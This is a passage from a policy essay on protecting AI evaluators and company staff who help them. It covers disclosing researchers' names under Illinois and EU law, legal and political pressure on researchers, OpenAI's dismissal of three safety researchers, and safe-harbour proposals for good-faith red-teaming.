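| A researcher's name | Harassers, hostile officials, a company's lawyers | Threats, visa refusals, demands for private messages | To check for personal conflicts of interest |
| The employer | Politicians or companies with influence over it | Pressure to end the project | To know who stands behind the study |
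| Funding | The developer, political opponents | Pressure on funders; claims that a rival is behind the work | To see financial dependence |
| An unpublished idea | Other researchers, the developer's own staff | Doing the study first | To compare the plan with the result |
| Prompts and test data | Developers, attackers | Training a model to pass; copying an attack | To repeat the test |
| Company staff who spoke to the researcher | Their managers | Dismissal, or exclusion from later projects | To judge how good the evidence is |

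Leaving a researcher's name out of a report protects them from strangers, but seldom from the developer, which usually knows who they are. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI approves each embedded staff member beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The public usually learns less; Reuters, for example, reported how many METR employees were working inside Anthropic but did not name them.

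Developers also see research ideas early, because anyone who applies for credits has to describe the planned study to the company whose model it will test. A public register would reveal the same idea to rival researchers unless the entry stayed sealed until the study ended.

### The Illinois personnel list

From 2028, an Illinois Act requires every audit report to include "a list of the personnel involved in the audit". The Act sets no minimum seniority, so the list seems to cover even a junior analyst who spent a week checking documents. The Act does not expressly ask for names, but listing people by job title instead would be risky. By comparison, since 2017, American firms that audit public companies have had to name the partner in charge, but not the junior staff.

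Because personal privacy is not a ground for redaction, an auditor can stay anonymous only if some other law forbids publishing the name. The United States has no general privacy statute that would stop a company from disclosing who did professional work for it. Illinois's doxing law lets victims sue someone who publishes their personal information so that others will harass them, but a developer that publishes a list because the state requires it has no such intent. The state's public-records law protects some personal information in officials' files, but this is little use if the same list is already on the developer's website.

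"Public safety" is the most promising ground for removing an auditor's name. If somebody had threatened the auditor, the developer could argue that the removal was necessary for safety, but a court might read the phrase to mean the safety of the public at large. The developer would also make the initial decision, and it might not care much about an auditor who had just criticised it.

The Act gives other documents more protection. An auditor's notes that reach state officials are exempt from public-records requests, so a record of an employee's interview is better protected than the interviewer's name.

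### How European law treats names

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers names even in professional documents, and anyone who publishes them needs a legal basis. A legal duty qualifies only if it comes from the law of the EU or a member state, so an audit firm in Paris or Berlin could not rely on the Illinois Act. It would probably have to show that publication served a legitimate interest that its employee's privacy did not outweigh, and the employee could object. Illinois allows redactions to comply with federal or state law but does not mention foreign law, so a firm with European staff might have to risk breaking one law to comply with the other.

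EU law can require the disclosure of personal data about experts. In *ClientEarth and PAN Europe v EFSA* (2015), two campaign groups asked which outside expert had made each comment on draft guidance about pesticides. The EU's food-safety authority had released the comments without attributing them. The Court of Justice agreed that the attributions were personal data but ruled for the campaigners. They had shown that many of the experts had ties to industry and that they needed the attributions to check the experts' impartiality, while the authority had given no specific reason to think that disclosure would harm anyone.

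In *Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a rule that let any member of the public see who ultimately owned a company. The court considered this too great an intrusion on privacy, although it accepted that journalists and civil society groups could have a legitimate interest in the information. A European register of AI studies might therefore have to limit who can see individuals' names, even if everything else in it were public.

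The 2019 regulation on food-safety studies presumes that publishing the names of people who test on vertebrate animals, or who gather toxicological data, would significantly harm their privacy. Those names stay out of the public file unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Animal researchers had faced threats for years, so legislators had a specific danger in mind. Researchers who write published studies do not get this protection.

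### Pressure on researchers

Most well-documented cases of pressure on researchers involve research on social media rather than AI. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data donated by volunteers. The company said the project broke its privacy rules and that it was acting in line with a Federal Trade Commission order. A commission official replied that the order did not prevent good-faith research, but the researchers still lost their access.

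Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive for a small organisation to defend. In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the group had collected data in breach of the platform's terms and cost the company tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed.

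In March 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan, began demanding records from groups that had studied election misinformation, and it subpoenaed Stanford University the next month. The committee believed the researchers had helped the government censor Americans. By June 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory had lost most of its staff, and the university had let its research manager's contract lapse. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure, and said the founding grants were running out. The Washington Post reported that students and scholars there felt worn down by online attacks.

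In December 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans, including a former EU commissioner and the heads of groups that monitor online hate and disinformation. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One of the five, Imran Ahmed, is a US permanent resident who runs the organisation that X had sued. He went to court, and two days after the announcement a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him. The dispute was about social media, but Ahmed's group also tests chatbots.

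OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas went to critics of the company rather than evaluators of its models. According to NBC News, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits during its lawsuit with Elon Musk. A sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, at his home. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and that Encode objected and handed over nothing. OpenAI said it had reason to ask who was funding groups that opposed its restructuring and whether they were working with Musk. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side in the case, so the question had some basis, but the demand for messages about legislation went well beyond funding. Tyler Johnston, who runs the tiny Midas Project, said being subpoenaed had made the group hard to insure.

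Anonymity would have done little to protect most of these people, who needed lawyers and money more. Ahmed and the others on the visa list led public organisations, and a subpoena can cover private messages whether or not the sender's name is on a report. Anonymity would help junior researchers more because they have no public role, especially foreign researchers in the United States, who could lose their right to stay. It would also help anyone whose report suddenly attracted attention online. None of these cases shows that naming someone in an AI safety report led to harm, but this is weak reassurance because such reports had few readers until this year.

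### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees who help outsiders have more to lose. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the company's own inquiry into the attack.

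The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. Balesni said he had OpenAI's permission to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on METR's team, and gave him a version without company secrets. Korbak also wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the messaging app Signal.

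On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

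The three fired researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR and put nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, reports Wang as saying the reason given was access to an executive's email. Wang had once needed that access for work and had asked OpenAI to remove it. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

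OpenAI rejects the three researchers' account. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went further than their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* notes that OpenAI has not published details of the "pattern of misconduct" it alleges.

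Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Mowshowitz is suspicious of OpenAI in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but he accepts that the company may have evidence about former employees that it cannot properly publish. Both accounts could also be partly true, since someone with permission to talk to an evaluator may still break a rule about how to do it. Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve because they delete the record that might have cleared Korbak. He called them a basic security practice, and they do protect people if a phone is stolen.

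Whoever is right, other employees don't know what their colleagues did wrong. Korbak, who is hardly a neutral witness, said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. That fear would be reasonable, and it could weaken an external study without leaving any sign in the report, because investigators can't list what employees decided not to tell them.

In their open letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Its November agreement with Apollo limits substantive interviews to approved employees, though those employees at least know that they are allowed to speak. All three criticised the new terms. According to the blog thezvi's summary, they object that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. METR has proposed instead that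 developers let evaluators interview staff privately.

The law would protect few of these conversations. In Illinois, a developer may not retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the Act, to state or federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include outside evaluators, or even the auditor whom the Act requires the developer to hire, though one added phrase would cover the auditor. A developer could therefore fire an engineer for telling the auditor about a hidden failure without breaking this rule, unless the engineer had also told someone on the list. California's list, which already applied when OpenAI dismissed the three, is much the same.

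### The safe-harbour proposal

Outside researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from famous films. In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, proposed that AI companies protect good-faith researchers from suspensions and lawsuits. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed a letter in support.

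Longpre and colleagues propose two safe harbours. Under the legal one, a developer promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The technical one protects researchers' accounts from suspension, which can also end a study. Developers worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants. This would also stop a company from admitting only researchers it likes. They say a company that prefers to do its own vetting should at least give reasons for a suspension and hear appeals.

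American lawmakers have done little to protect outside researchers. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, declined to create an exemption from copyright law for research on bias and other flaws in AI. The office thought that researchers' main problems came from companies' terms of service, which an exemption would not change. The AI laws of California and Illinois protect some employees who report dangers, but those laws and New York's give outside researchers no safe harbour. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research as hacking, but that policy was not written for tests of bias or deception, and it doesn't stop companies from suing.

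Some developers already promised not to sue people who reported security flaws. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such reporting programmes for companies, published a standard promise for AI research that its clients can adopt. The broadest commitment is in the European code of practice. Its signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, agree not to retaliate by legal or technical means against the independent evaluators to whom they give access after a model's release. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission, which also protects test data.

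This provides most of what Longpre and colleagues asked for, but only to evaluators whom the developer has accepted. It does not protect a student with an ordinary account, and a developer's promise cannot protect anyone from a congressional committee or a visa officer.

### Should reports name people?

Some conflicts of interest belong to individuals rather than institutions. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. If a report names only the evaluator's organisation, readers have to trust that the organisation checked each employee's investments, previous jobs and pending job offers. Names also let readers look up a researcher's history. Anyone reading the Hugging Face report could find Greenblatt's public statements from before the investigation, and could later learn that METR had hired him. Researchers often want credit as well, especially early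 in their careers.

Responsibility for errors is a weaker reason to name everyone. One named signatory gives readers someone to contact about mistakes and prevents the organisation from blaming a nameless team. Junior analysts seldom choose the method or write the conclusion, so naming them would do little except make them targets too.

| Option | What readers can check | Main benefit to researchers | Main weakness |
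|---|---|---|---|
| Name everyone at once | Each person's record and conflicts | Credit for their work | Exposes junior staff |
| Name institutions only | The organisation's funding and record | Protection from strangers | Hides personal conflicts; outsiders may easily guess the members of a small team |
| Name people later | Each person's record, after a delay | Protection while a dispute is most heated | The report may be out of date by then, and the threat may not be over |
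| Give a regulator a confidential list | Only that an official has the names | Protection from the public | The regulator may leak the list, or may itself be hostile |

Delayed disclosure suits information that will stop being sensitive, such as the name of an unreleased model. A threat to a person may last much longer, so a fixed date for naming people makes less sense unless they can ask for an extension.

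Regulators already hold confidential names in other fields. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, officials receive researchers' names but keep them off the public portal. EU law on financial audits normally requires the auditor to sign the report publicly, but lets countries withhold the name if publishing it could create an imminent and significant threat to someone's safety. The authorities must still know who the auditor is. Illinois could copy this rule, but it would have to change how it handles audit reports, because officials there receive only the redacted copy and might not have an auditor's name if the developer removed it.

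The custodian of the names should be chosen carefully. After X sued another critic, Media Matters, in November 2023, the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations of the group. A federal court later blocked Texas's demand for documents as probable retaliation. An AI evaluator might reasonably hesitate to give an elected prosecutor a list of its staff. An accreditation body with no power to prosecute would be safer, as long as it had to disclose the names if a court needed them.

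A sensible default would combine these options by naming the organisation and the person who led the work, letting other members choose whether to be named, and describing every relevant conflict of interest even when the name is withheld. Tern, the fictional evaluator of Lark 5, might write: "Four people did this study, and Ana Ruiz led it. One of the others worked for Larkfield until 2025 and took no part in scoring the results." Readers would learn about the conflict without learning which of the other three researchers had it, though people at Larkfield would recognise their former colleague.

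Company staff need stricter protection because the people most able to punish them are also the most likely to recognise them. Removing a name achieves little if the report attributes a remark to "an engineer on the reward team" and the team has three members. Evaluators can describe sources more broadly, combine several interviews, or find a document that shows the same thing. METR already has similar habits for protecting developers' secrets. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that staff use codenames such as "playful-panda" for access to unreleased models, even when both people in a conversation know which developer they mean, and keep a log of slips and near-misses. METR could use the same habits to protect the employees it interviews.
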